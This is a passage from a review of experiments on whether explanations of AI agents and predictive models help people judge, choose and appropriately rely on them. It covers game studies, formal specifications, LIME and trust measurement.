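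The players had some knowledge of payoffs. Eight of the ten pairs listed building new bases, known as expansions, as critical events. New bases bring in more resources, and one participant explained that a player with a stronger economy "will likely win in the end". Yet seven of those eight pairs missed at least one of the game's eight expansions. Five pairs missed the last one, when they had hundreds of objects and events to follow. Some missed an expansion 90 seconds into the game, when the map had only 13 objects.

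Penney and colleagues traced nine of the missed expansions to pairs being distracted, in eight cases by units that were fighting or looked about to fight. Pairs also stopped recording scouting once the fighting began, although the players kept scouting and one participant had called scouting critical. Another participant complained that too much was happening at once: "I can't keep track of all of it".

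An expansion missing from a pair's notes doesn't prove that they failed to see it. The study also did not measure whether anyone judged the players' quality correctly, and it had no novice group for comparison. Still, it suggests that people can know which events decide a game and fail to watch for them. A summary of important moments could help, but only if it included quiet events such as expansions as well as battles.

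The players' questions also suggest what experts want from an explanation. Participants asked each other 202 questions, of which 148 were about what was happening and only 21 were about why a player had or hadn't done something. About half of those 21 came up when a player did something unexpected or failed to do something expected. Pairs who thought the play was standard saw little to ask about. Saliency maps and counterfactuals explain why an agent acted as it did, so experts may have little use for them until an agent departs from normal play. The proportions might have differed if participants had been questioning an explanation system, since people may not ask a partner questions the partner can't answer.

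### After-Action Review for AI

Some of the same researchers later developed a procedure to make such assessments more systematic. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted a debriefing method that the U.S. Army devised in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. AAR/AI is for people who know the task and have to decide whether, and in which circumstances, to rely on an agent. It has seven steps:

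1. A facilitator explains how the evaluation will work and introduces the situation.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objectives.
3. The assessor says what should happen in the next few rounds.
4. The assessor watches those rounds and describes what actually happened.
5. The assessor says why it happened, writes down anything good, bad or interesting, and then sees the agent's explanation.
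6. The assessor says whether they would let the agent make these decisions for them and what they would change.
7. At the end of the session, the assessor fills in a questionnaire about the whole task.

The researchers repeated steps 3 to 6 after every three decisions by the agent. Assessors commit to an expectation and an interpretation before they see the explanation, which makes it harder for them to adopt the agent's reasoning and believe they had agreed with it all along. Step 6 is close to a choice task, except that the assessor accepts or rejects one agent instead of comparing several.

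The researchers tried the procedure in two studies with a custom game built in StarCraft II. In the second study, they also compared two kinds of explanation. One gave only the value the agent assigned to each possible action, while the other showed part of the agent's search tree, which contains the actions it considered and the situations it predicted would follow. Both explained the same decisions by the same agent, so only the amount of information differed.

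Participants said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts and think logically about the agent. Those who saw the search tree could also show that some of the agent's predictions were wrong. Unlike a description of strategy, the tree includes a forecast of how the game will respond, so someone who knows the game can compare that forecast with their own expectations and with what happens next.

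Both studies were qualitative, and the second varied the explanation, not the procedure, so they don't establish that people find more faults with AAR/AI than without it. There is better evidence that the Army's method helps human teams. Dodge and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall.

### Novices and experts working with an agent

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) compared people of different skill more directly, in two experiments with the building game Minecraft. An agent gathered materials and crafted items while a human player built a house. The first experiment tested how well explanations helped people follow what the agent was doing, and the second tested whether explanations helped people work with it.

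In the first experiment, 48 people watched three sessions of about ten minutes. One session had no explanation, one had a short status text stating the agent's current decision, and one had a decision tree showing the conditions behind the decision. Every two minutes, the researchers stopped the game and asked questions at three levels: what was happening, how the agent was making its decisions, and what it would do next.

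Neither explanation made a significant difference to how well people knew what was happening, probably because they could already see both players' screens. Both explanations improved people's answers about how the agent decided (p < 0.05 for the status text and p < 0.001 for the tree), but only the tree improved their predictions (p < 0.05). By these measures, the tree gave people the best understanding.

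For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 30 people who had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each person built the house alone, then three more times with the agent, once for each kind of explanation. Their solo build times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

Novices finished the house faster with the status text than with no explanation (p < 0.05), but the decision tree did not help them. Experts took longer with an explanation than without one (p < 0.05). They were also slower when the display included the agent's guesses about what the human was doing as well as its own decisions (p < 0.05). People had learned the most about the agent from the decision tree in the first experiment, but it helped neither group work faster in the second. Participants still rated the agent with the decision tree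 as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent with no explanation.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that the agent already behaved much as the experts expected, so reading about it took them more time than it saved. If so, expertise can substitute for an explanation, at least when the agent's behaviour is mostly predictable, whereas the Pacman researchers proposed that expertise makes an explanation more useful.

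The result may not carry over to choosing an agent. The experts had to read the explanations while building under time pressure, whereas someone choosing an agent beforehand can take time to study it. The groups were also small, and the researchers decided to divide participants by skill only after seeing the building times. Even the novices knew how to play, so the experiment provides little evidence about complete beginners.

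### Explanations in familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Researchers can also vary expertise by giving people different tasks. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) did this with models that make single predictions. In one task, 782 people judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people judged whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first task.

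Each person judged 32 cases. They made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. A control group saw no explanations and another group saw counterfactuals. Each of the other three groups saw a different kind:

- Feature importance shows how much the model relies on each type of information.
- Feature contribution shows how much each fact about the case pushed the prediction one way or the other.
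- Nearest neighbours shows similar cases.

*Are Explanations Helpful?* examines whether explanations improved people's understanding of a model, their awareness of when it was uncertain, and their ability to trust it only when it was right. Many of the explanations achieved none of these aims in the task that people knew little about. In the more familiar task, feature contribution achieved more of them than the other kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals, which resemble the way people explain decisions to each other, did not seem to help people judge when to trust the model, even in the familiar task. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), which describes three experiments and includes a more complex model, reports the same pattern.

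These experiments fit the idea that people need some knowledge of a task to use an explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of that knowledge. Crime and forestry differ in many other ways, including how strongly people feel about them. The researchers also measured how much people thought they knew. Most people have opinions about who is likely to reoffend, but few have checked them against the facts, so they may resemble the Pacman player who is confident that the agent that survives longest will score the most.

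### Judging an agent from a complete specification

People might still judge poorly even when they have all the information. Researchers have tested this with formal specifications, which state in logical notation what an agent may do. Many engineers consider these specifications easy for people to interpret because every symbol has an exact meaning that they can put into words.

Suppose a robot wins a game if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one space of an enemy. In signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for rules about behaviour over time, a specification for the robot could be

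$$\varphi = \mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}(\text{at goal}) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(\text{distance to enemy} > 1)$$

Here $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", both within the first 30 steps. A specification is valid if every path $\tau$ that satisfies it wins the game:

$$\text{for all } \tau: \quad \tau \models \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \tau \text{ wins}$$

The specification above is valid. Without its second half, it would be invalid because it would allow the robot to walk straight into an enemy, even though it would still allow many winning paths.

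In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge specifications for a simple game of capture the flag. Participants learned the rules and the notation and practised with feedback. They then each decided, in 30 cases, whether the specification guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or was impossible to satisfy. The enemies never moved, so participants had all the information they needed to answer.

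People judged the specifications correctly 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan, when they should have considered every plan the specification allowed.

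Participants' scores did not differ significantly whether they saw a formula, an English translation or a decision tree. Participants more familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such notations, scored slightly higher (rank correlation 0.279, p = 0.019). But the 13 who knew the field well were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's judgement by making them work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged whether ten specifications were valid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In two of the three groups, participants had to draw paths for the robot before they answered. They could call a specification valid only after drawing three paths that obeyed it and won, or invalid only after drawing one that obeyed it and lost. For one of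 these groups, the software rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.453), although the people who drew paths spent about twice as long on the task. The paths also show that understanding a specification and judging it are different skills. When a specification was valid, people who judged it correctly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it, but when it was invalid, people who judged it incorrectly were more likely to have done so. They had understood the specification well enough to find several ways to win while obeying it, but had not found the way to lose. Some people who correctly called a specification invalid had drawn a losing path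 that it did not allow.

One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught without breaking the specification, the participant only had to check whether it would reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, may be better at this than experts in logic.

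These results complicate the claim that people choose badly because they lack expertise. The participants knew the rules and had an exact description of what the agent was allowed to do. They could have deduced the outcomes from this information, yet many got them wrong. In such a situation, knowledge of payoffs would help mainly by letting people remember how a way of playing usually turns out instead of working it out from the rules.

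Judging a specification is harder than choosing an agent in one respect, because a single losing path makes the specification invalid, while choosing an agent only requires comparing average results. Siu and colleagues recommend testing a format closer to a choice task, in which people see several specifications and are asked which one is valid. They suggest this might reduce people's tendency to approve whatever they are shown.

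### Why experts may choose no better

Experts may ignore explanations. A study of AI for kidney transplantation, which combined nine months of interviews and workshops with a literature review, reports that experts such as surgeons prefer few or no explanations in easy cases but want them available for hard ones. This may be a sensible use of their time, but an expert will then look at an explanation only after recognising that a case is hard. If an agent behaved normally in the situations the expert happened to watch, the expert would have no reason to look at its explanations.

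Experts may also judge an agent by their own way of playing. Kim and colleagues asked 20 experienced StarCraft players to play against programs from AI competitions and rank them. According to Dodge and colleagues, the players' evaluations differed from those used in the competitions, and each player's own ability strongly influenced their ratings. A player who loses easily to a program may have trouble telling it from a slightly better one, while a stronger player can see the weaknesses of both.

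But the players were not necessarily wrong. The competitions measured how often programs beat one another, while the players judged how well the programs played against a human. Penney and colleagues note that some StarCraft programs rely on strategies that work against other programs but not against people. The best program may depend on the opponent, as with the tic-tac-toe agents. To find out whether experts choose well, researchers would have to state the opponent as well as the goal.

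A more serious problem arises when an agent wins by unfamiliar means. Knowledge of payoffs comes from past games, mostly between people, and may not apply to a strategy that no person has used. An expert could take the agent's best moves for mistakes. Even novices made a similar error in 2018, when they watched the best Pacman agent's opening moves and marked it down for taking risks. But the StarCraft players asked about half of their "why" questions when something unexpected happened or something expected did not, so unfamiliar play may also prompt experts to look at an explanation. None of these studies tested whether the explanation would change the experts' minds.

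Familiarity can also interfere with reasoning. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Vinter and colleagues with computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. When a specification referred to things in the real world, participants tended to rely on everyday assumptions about those things instead of following the logic. A Pacman expert could similarly read "avoids ghosts" as describing how a good human player avoids them.

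### An experiment to test the claim

To find out whether missing payoff knowledge explains the 2023 result, researchers would have to teach the payoffs to a randomly chosen group and compare it with an untaught group. Random assignment would make the groups alike on average in everything except the teaching. Comparing existing experts with novices isn't enough, because their habits and preferences can differ too.

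The experiment would have four groups. Half of the participants would see an explanation of each agent's strategy, and the other half would not. Half of the participants in each condition would learn which strategies work well. Everyone would then do the same choice task, where the goal would be points in some questions and survival in others.

To avoid giving away the answers, the lesson could use recorded games by other agents, some aggressive and some cautious, and show how long each game lasted and how many points it earned. People who don't get this lesson should spend the same time on something unrelated. Everyone should also learn how to read the explanations, so that a lack of AI knowledge can't account for the result. People who saw the 2023 counterfactuals were still wrong about nearly half of the agents, so a plain and accurate description of each strategy would suit this test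 better.

An idealised case shows what to expect. Suppose that everyone without the lesson holds the survival belief, that the lesson corrects it completely, and that people without an explanation can't tell the agents apart. The average scores on the five questions from 2023 would then be:

| | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 2.5 | 5 |

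Neither the explanation nor the lesson helps alone, but together they produce a perfect score. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of one thing depends on the presence of another. If $\bar y$ is a group's average score, with $E$ for the explanation and $L$ for the lesson, the estimate of the interaction is

$$\hat I = (\bar y_{E+L} - \bar y_{L}) - (\bar y_{E} - \bar y_{\text{neither}})$$

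In the idealised case, the explanation's benefit is 2.5 questions larger for people who had the lesson than for people who did not. A real difference would be much smaller, because people learn imperfectly from both lessons and explanations.

A reasonable target is an interaction of 0.4 standard deviations, which is a little under half a question if answers vary like coin flips. With $n$ people in each group and standard deviation $\sigma$, each group's average has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The estimate combines four independent averages, so its variance is $4\sigma^2/n$ and its standard error is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

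To have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction with a two-tailed test at the 0.05 level, the true effect must be about $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors. Setting $0.4\sigma = 2.8 \times 2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{4 \times 2.8^2}{0.4^2} = \frac{31.36}{0.16} = 196$$

The experiment therefore needs about 196 people per group, or 784 in total. A comparison of two groups could detect a difference of the same size with 98 people in each. With 27 people per group, the average in the 2023 experiment, the chance of detecting the interaction would be about 18%. At the 2023 rate of $5 per participant, basic payments for the larger experiment would total roughly $4,000, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

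A clear interaction between the lesson and the explanation would support Huber and colleagues' account. If the lesson improved choices equally with and without the explanation, people would need payoff knowledge but could already see enough of each strategy in the summaries. If the explanation improved choices equally with and without the lesson, the 2023 counterfactuals were probably too weak. If people who understood the agents and had learned the payoffs still chose badly, the difficulty would be combining the two, as it seems to have been for many people who judged the formal specifications.

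## Understanding a predictive model and relying on it appropriately

The gap between understanding and good decisions also appears outside games, when people use a model that makes one prediction at a time, such as the price of an apartment. These users decide in each case whether to follow the model, rather than choosing between agents. Their reliance is appropriate if they follow the model where it does well and overrule it where it does badly. In two large experiments, the people who were best at predicting a model's output made no better use of it than others. But explanations helped people choose between two models when one had a fault that anyone could recognise.

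### A visible model and an obvious mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Some participants could see these amounts, while for others the model was a black box. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used all eight features on the screen. Both versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one apartment, so almost any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

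For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. If $m$ is the model's prediction, $u_m$ the participant's guess at it and $u_a$ the participant's own estimate, then

$$\text{simulation error} = |m - u_m|, \qquad \text{deviation} = |m - u_a|$$

Low simulation error means a person can predict the model's output, and low deviation means their own estimate stays close to that output.

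In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the inner workings of the two-feature model predicted its outputs better than everyone else (p < 0.001). But they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. The sample was large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how far participants' estimates deviated from the model's, so the researchers probably didn't miss a large effect.

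The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would notice a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. People who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people with the black box did (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 people and prices one-tenth as high gave the same results.

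The other unusual apartment was a real one, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. In both experiments, people who saw the model's workings made larger errors on the apartment's price than people who had the model but couldn't see its workings. People who had no model made smaller errors than those who had one. However, seeing the workings did not significantly change how far people deviated from the model's prediction. This is a little odd, because when an estimate lies between the true price and the prediction, a larger error means a smaller deviation.

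People most likely missed the mistakes because they overlooked the strange layout while taking in the model's details. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the workings almost disappeared.

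This failure differs from the one Huber and colleagues proposed for Pacman. Most people probably know that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment, so they had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it. More explanation can make this worse. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight amounts were the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices, although the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

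The third experiment also tested reliance more directly. A low deviation can mean that a person followed the model or that they already agreed with it. With an estimate from before ($u_1$) and after ($u_2$) seeing the prediction, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

This measure of reliance is 0 if the person ignores the model, 0.5 if they move halfway to its prediction and 1 if they adopt it. People gave about the same weight to the visible two-feature model as to the eight-feature black box, so the earlier result did not depend on the choice of measure.

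### Predicting an AI's answer and deciding with its help

Researchers often test explanations by asking people to predict an AI's output, partly because experiments with real decisions cost more. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examines whether both kinds of test lead to the same conclusions about explanations.

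In one study, people saw photographs of 24 meals. The question for each meal was whether fat made up more than a certain share of its nutrients, and a simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. Each AI answer came with one of two kinds of explanation, either photographs of four meals the AI considered similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the prediction task, 183 people knew the true fat content and had to say what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 65 other people saw the AI's answer and explanation and then gave their own answer. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session.

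| Task and measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction: trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% |
| Decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision: trusted this AI more | 35% | 65% |

Neither explanation was detectably better in the prediction task. In the decision task, people overruled the AI's mistakes more often when the explanation showed similar meals than when it listed ingredients (p = 0.01), yet most of them trusted the AI with the ingredient list more. A developer who relied on the prediction scores would have missed this difference, and one who relied on the decision-makers' reported trust would have chosen the ingredient list, which left more errors uncorrected.

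Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks require different amounts of attention. Predicting the AI well requires studying the explanation, but someone making a decision can skip it and accept the AI's answer. The researchers also had 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. This fits the idea that talking about an explanation makes people study it, but the group was small and differed from the online participants in other ways.

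Different people did the two tasks, so the experiment can't show whether a person who predicts an AI well also decides well with it. It compared explanations and showed that two of them can help people equally well on one task but not on the other. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The explanations also helped somewhat. People got 74% of the decisions right with an explanation, 68% with only the AI's answer (p = 0.02) and 46% with no AI. But even with explanations, people did no better than if they had accepted every AI answer, which would have got 75% right.

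### Explanations that exposed the worse of two classifiers

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), in which people chose between two classifiers that sorted texts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One was trained on messages from online discussion groups, and the other on the same messages after the researchers removed many words that would not help classify texts from elsewhere.

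| Classifier | Accuracy on messages from the same groups | Accuracy on websites about religion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who looked only at the usual test, on messages from the same source, would choose the wrong classifier.

The explanations came from a method called LIME, which finds the words that most influenced a prediction. It deletes random words from a text many times over and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simple model to these results, giving more weight to the altered texts that are closest to the original. The explanation is the simple model $g$ with the lowest total of two penalties:

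$$\text{misfit}(g) + \text{complexity}(g)$$

The misfit is high when $g$ matches the classifier poorly on texts close to the original, and the complexity is high when $g$ is hard for a person to understand. In the experiment, $g$ could use at most six words.

Participants on Mechanical Turk, who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning, saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for up to six documents, then chose the one they thought would do better in the real world. They were good at this with every version of the explanations that Ribeiro and colleagues tried.

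The original classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A reader who sees the classifier treat "Posting" as a sign of atheism can tell at once that it has learned something useless.

Unlike people judging a Pacman strategy, these participants only had to recognise that a word was irrelevant. This shortcut works only if the reader is right about the word. In the hotel reviews mentioned earlier, "Chicago" looked irrelevant but helped to identify fakes.

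People also did much better when an algorithm picked documents that together covered as many influential words as possible than when it picked them at random. Amir and Amir found a similar benefit from choosing more informative video clips of Pacman agents.

Ribeiro and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their experiment doesn't measure how much the explanations helped. They cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same kind of data without noticing what was wrong. That makes it plausible that the explanations were responsible for the result, but the comparison is indirect.

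In a smaller experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing explanations of the predictions, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

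Here, understanding rose and trust fell, as it should for a bad classifier. But the experiment had no good classifier for comparison, so the explanations might have lowered trust in a good one too. The students knew about machine learning and had recently seen the classifier fail on a husky in the snow, which made the problem easier to spot.

### Telling people where a model fails

Developers can also tell users directly how often a model is right for a particular kind of case. Suppose the model is right with probability $p_k$ on cases of type $k$, and the user is right with probability $h_k$ alone. A user who knows nothing else about the case should follow the model when

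$$p_k > h_k$$

Users have to work out $p_k$ themselves if they are given only an explanation of the model's reasoning, but not if they are told, for example, that "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance."

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such statements with 225 people. Each participant did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. In each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw a simulated AI's predictions, and a third saw the predictions and, for ten of the 30 cases, a description of how the AI did on that type of case. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five in one difficult group and one of five in the other.

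The descriptions' effect on accuracy varied by task. For reviews, people with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone, by between 6 and 22 percentage points, while people who saw only the predictions were not significantly more accurate. For birds, people with descriptions gained between 0 and 16 points over people working alone (p = 0.048). For satellite images there was no significant difference, probably because people already got about 90% right without help.

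These comparisons combine the effect of the descriptions with that of the AI. Comparing people who had the descriptions with people who saw only the predictions isolates the effect of the descriptions, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between these two groups in any task. With about 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The clearest benefit was for two similar kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People could tell them apart without help, but people who saw only the AI's predictions did significantly worse because they trusted the predictions. Those who also saw a description did significantly better than those who saw only the predictions. The description helped because it made people aware of an error they already knew how to correct.

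Cabrera and colleagues also report that the descriptions led people to follow the AI more on the 20 ordinary cases. This would make sense, since a user who receives specific warnings has more reason to trust the AI when there is no warning. On average, people with descriptions did follow the AI more on these cases, but the researchers don't report a significant difference from people with predictions alone.

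The fake reviews show how much of this information users left unused. A review is either fake or genuine, so when the AI is right on only 20% of one type, a user can be right on 80% by always giving the opposite answer. The table gives the best score a user could get from the descriptions alone.

| Type of review | Cases | Correct if the user always follows the AI | Correct if the user reverses it where it is usually wrong |
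|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Under 50 words | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| More than three exclamation marks | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 22 (73%) | 26 (87%) |

The published figures imply that people with descriptions averaged only about 70% accuracy, slightly less than if they had accepted every prediction. They did no better than the other participants on the two difficult groups. The researchers suggest that people didn't know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one may hesitate to contradict an AI based only on a percentage.

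Practice seems to help. Among people given descriptions of the AI's performance on reviews, accuracy rose by about 0.6 of a percentage point per case (p = 0.020), or 18 points from the first case to the last. But the AI made eight errors in the 30 cases, which gave people plenty of chances to learn. They would probably learn more slowly with a more accurate AI, because they would see errors less often.

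Descriptions of this kind also depend on someone having found and measured the model's weak spots, so they leave out any failure the developer missed. LIME, by contrast, helped people who had no performance figures to recognise a problem.

### Satisfaction as a misleading measure

People who saw Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions did not trust the AI more, find it more helpful or express more interest in using it again. These ratings alone would not have shown the improvement on the woodpeckers.

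Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) criticize such ratings more strongly in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, arguing that almost any coherent explanation will satisfy users more than none. A study that compares a new explanation with no explanation therefore proves little. They propose comparing the new explanation with a placebic one, which sounds like a reason but contains no useful information.

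They tested this with a chess assistant that taught two tactics, forks and pins. Participants solved up to ten practice puzzles, in which the assistant recommended a move after a mistake, and then up to five test puzzles without help. One group saw only the recommended moves. A second also saw placebic explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers scored each puzzle as

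$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

so that people scored more for solving it quickly and with few mistakes.

| Explanation | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

On the test puzzles, people who had seen useful explanations did better than people who had seen placebic ones (p = 0.024), but not significantly better than people who had seen none. The placebic group did best during practice and worst on the test. The researchers excluded 44% of the test attempts from these scores because they judged them unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes, but they removed similar shares from each group.

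The satisfaction ratings did not support the researchers' main claim. The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.504) or with the assistant (p = 0.851), and the group without explanations was nominally the most satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. They also take the lack of a difference between placebic and useful explanations as evidence that people find both equally satisfying, but with only about 30 people per group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

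Other studies don't show a consistent effect either. In the meal experiment, people trusted the AI more and found it more helpful when it gave explanations, but participants in the Pacman study were less satisfied when given counterfactuals. The claim that almost any explanation raises satisfaction is therefore too strong. The chess study better supports the narrower claim that users may not notice which explanations help them. People given useful explanations outperformed people given placebic ones, but did not rate their explanations as significantly more informative (p = 0.213).

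In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) compared seven kinds of explanation with each other and with no explanation in an experiment with 286 people. Participants answered 14 questions about everyday situations with advice from an agent that was wrong five times. They then rated how understandable and usable the explanations were on a 30-item questionnaire scored from 30 to 210.

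Counterfactuals got the highest average rating, 177, compared with 158 for no explanation (p = 0.012). Tables of probabilities got the lowest, 145. These ratings were a poor guide to how an explanation would affect decisions, because the groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the agent, their accuracy, the time they took or how often they followed its advice, whether that advice was right or wrong.

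These counterfactuals may have been more popular than those in the Pacman experiment because people wrote them. They were short sentences describing how a situation would have to change to make another answer more likely, and the researchers had tested them in advance. The Pacman counterfactuals were computer-generated images, often with visible flaws. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because even people who saw no explanations gave scores well above the neutral 120 to statements that were mostly about explanations.

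Silva and colleagues found that people who gave higher ratings answered slightly more questions correctly (ρ = 0.15, p = 0.01). They take this as a sign that explainability improves performance, but performance could instead have influenced the ratings. Participants saw the right answer and their running score after every question, and those who were doing well may have rated the explanations more favorably.

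### Whether choosing an agent measures trust

Because people's ratings are unreliable, researchers have looked for ways to measure trust through behaviour. In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, Miller (2022) distinguishes perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which they show by relying on a machine when they have something to lose. He argues that an experiment measuring how an explanation affects demonstrated trust needs a task with a measurable result, some risk to the participant, a choice of whether to rely on the machine, and machines whose trustworthiness the researchers have varied.

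The last requirement matters because a good explanation should lower trust in a bad machine. The husky experiment does not meet it because every student saw the same bad classifier. An experiment in which people choose between agents of known quality can meet all four requirements, and Miller presents the 2021 Pacman experiment as one of three suitable designs.

He is more critical of measures based on agreement. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, compare how closely a person's answers $Y_h$ match the AI's answers $Y_a$ with how closely they match the correct answers $Y$. Leaving out an adjustment for time, their measure is

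$$T = \frac{I(Y_h; Y_a)}{I(Y_h; Y)}$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one set of answers reveals about another. A value above 1 indicates too much trust and a value below 1 too little. Miller objects that agreement isn't reliance. People who labelled satellite images correctly 90% of the time without help, for example, would agree with a good AI even if they ignored it. He suggests hiding the AI's answer and asking people whether they want to use it or answer for themselves.

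By the same standard, the Pacman choice task shows which agent a participant trusts more, but not whether they trust either one. Miller adopts a definition from Jacovi and colleagues, under which a person trusts a machine if they believe it will do a particular job in a particular context and accept the risk that it won't. A participant who has to pick one of two agents may believe that both will play badly, and so trust neither.

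Another of Miller's designs avoids this by letting people choose between using an agent and doing the task themselves. Hussein and colleagues used a version of it in a study of robot swarms. But the results of this design depend on people's confidence in their own ability, so someone may use an agent they barely trust because they trust themselves even less.

The low stakes of the 2023 experiment, in which a wrong choice cost participants 5 cents, are a weaker objection. Miller points to evidence that small bonuses affect behavior in online experiments and considers them enough to create a risk, but he warns against applying the results to decisions with much higher stakes.

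We also can't tell from a wrong choice why a person's trust was misplaced. Someone may understand a Pacman agent perfectly and be wrong only about the game. They still trust the agent to do the job, so their wrong choice is correctly counted as unwarranted trust.

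## Choosing among language-model agents

Each agent in the game studies played one game, and its results showed how well it played. Agents built on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can be used for many different tasks. They take written instructions and use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) reviewed the marketing of 102 products sold as AI agents. Companies advertised them for operating other software on the user's behalf, for making things such as slides and websites, and for research and advice.

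Nobody can test every language-model agent on every job a user might have, the way researchers tested Pacman agents, and many of these jobs have no agreed score. Users rarely see a summary of an agent's strategy. They learn about the agent by talking to it, or from its developer's descriptions, other people's opinions and test scores. The person who picks the agent usually also picks its jobs, so someone who picks a sensible agent but misjudges its abilities can still give it the wrong work.

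### How people pick a model

Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *One Is Not Enough*, had ten people in their twenties, all users of several models, keep a diary for four days. All ten had a main model and turned to others for second opinions or special tasks. The researchers found that first impressions, the opinions of experts and acquaintances, and cost shaped these preferences. One participant had trusted Claude with writing ever since an early comparison in which ChatGPT seemed to be "showing off with fancy words". Another relied on what AI researchers wrote on LinkedIn, and a third looked only at test scores and switched as soon as a new model scored higher.

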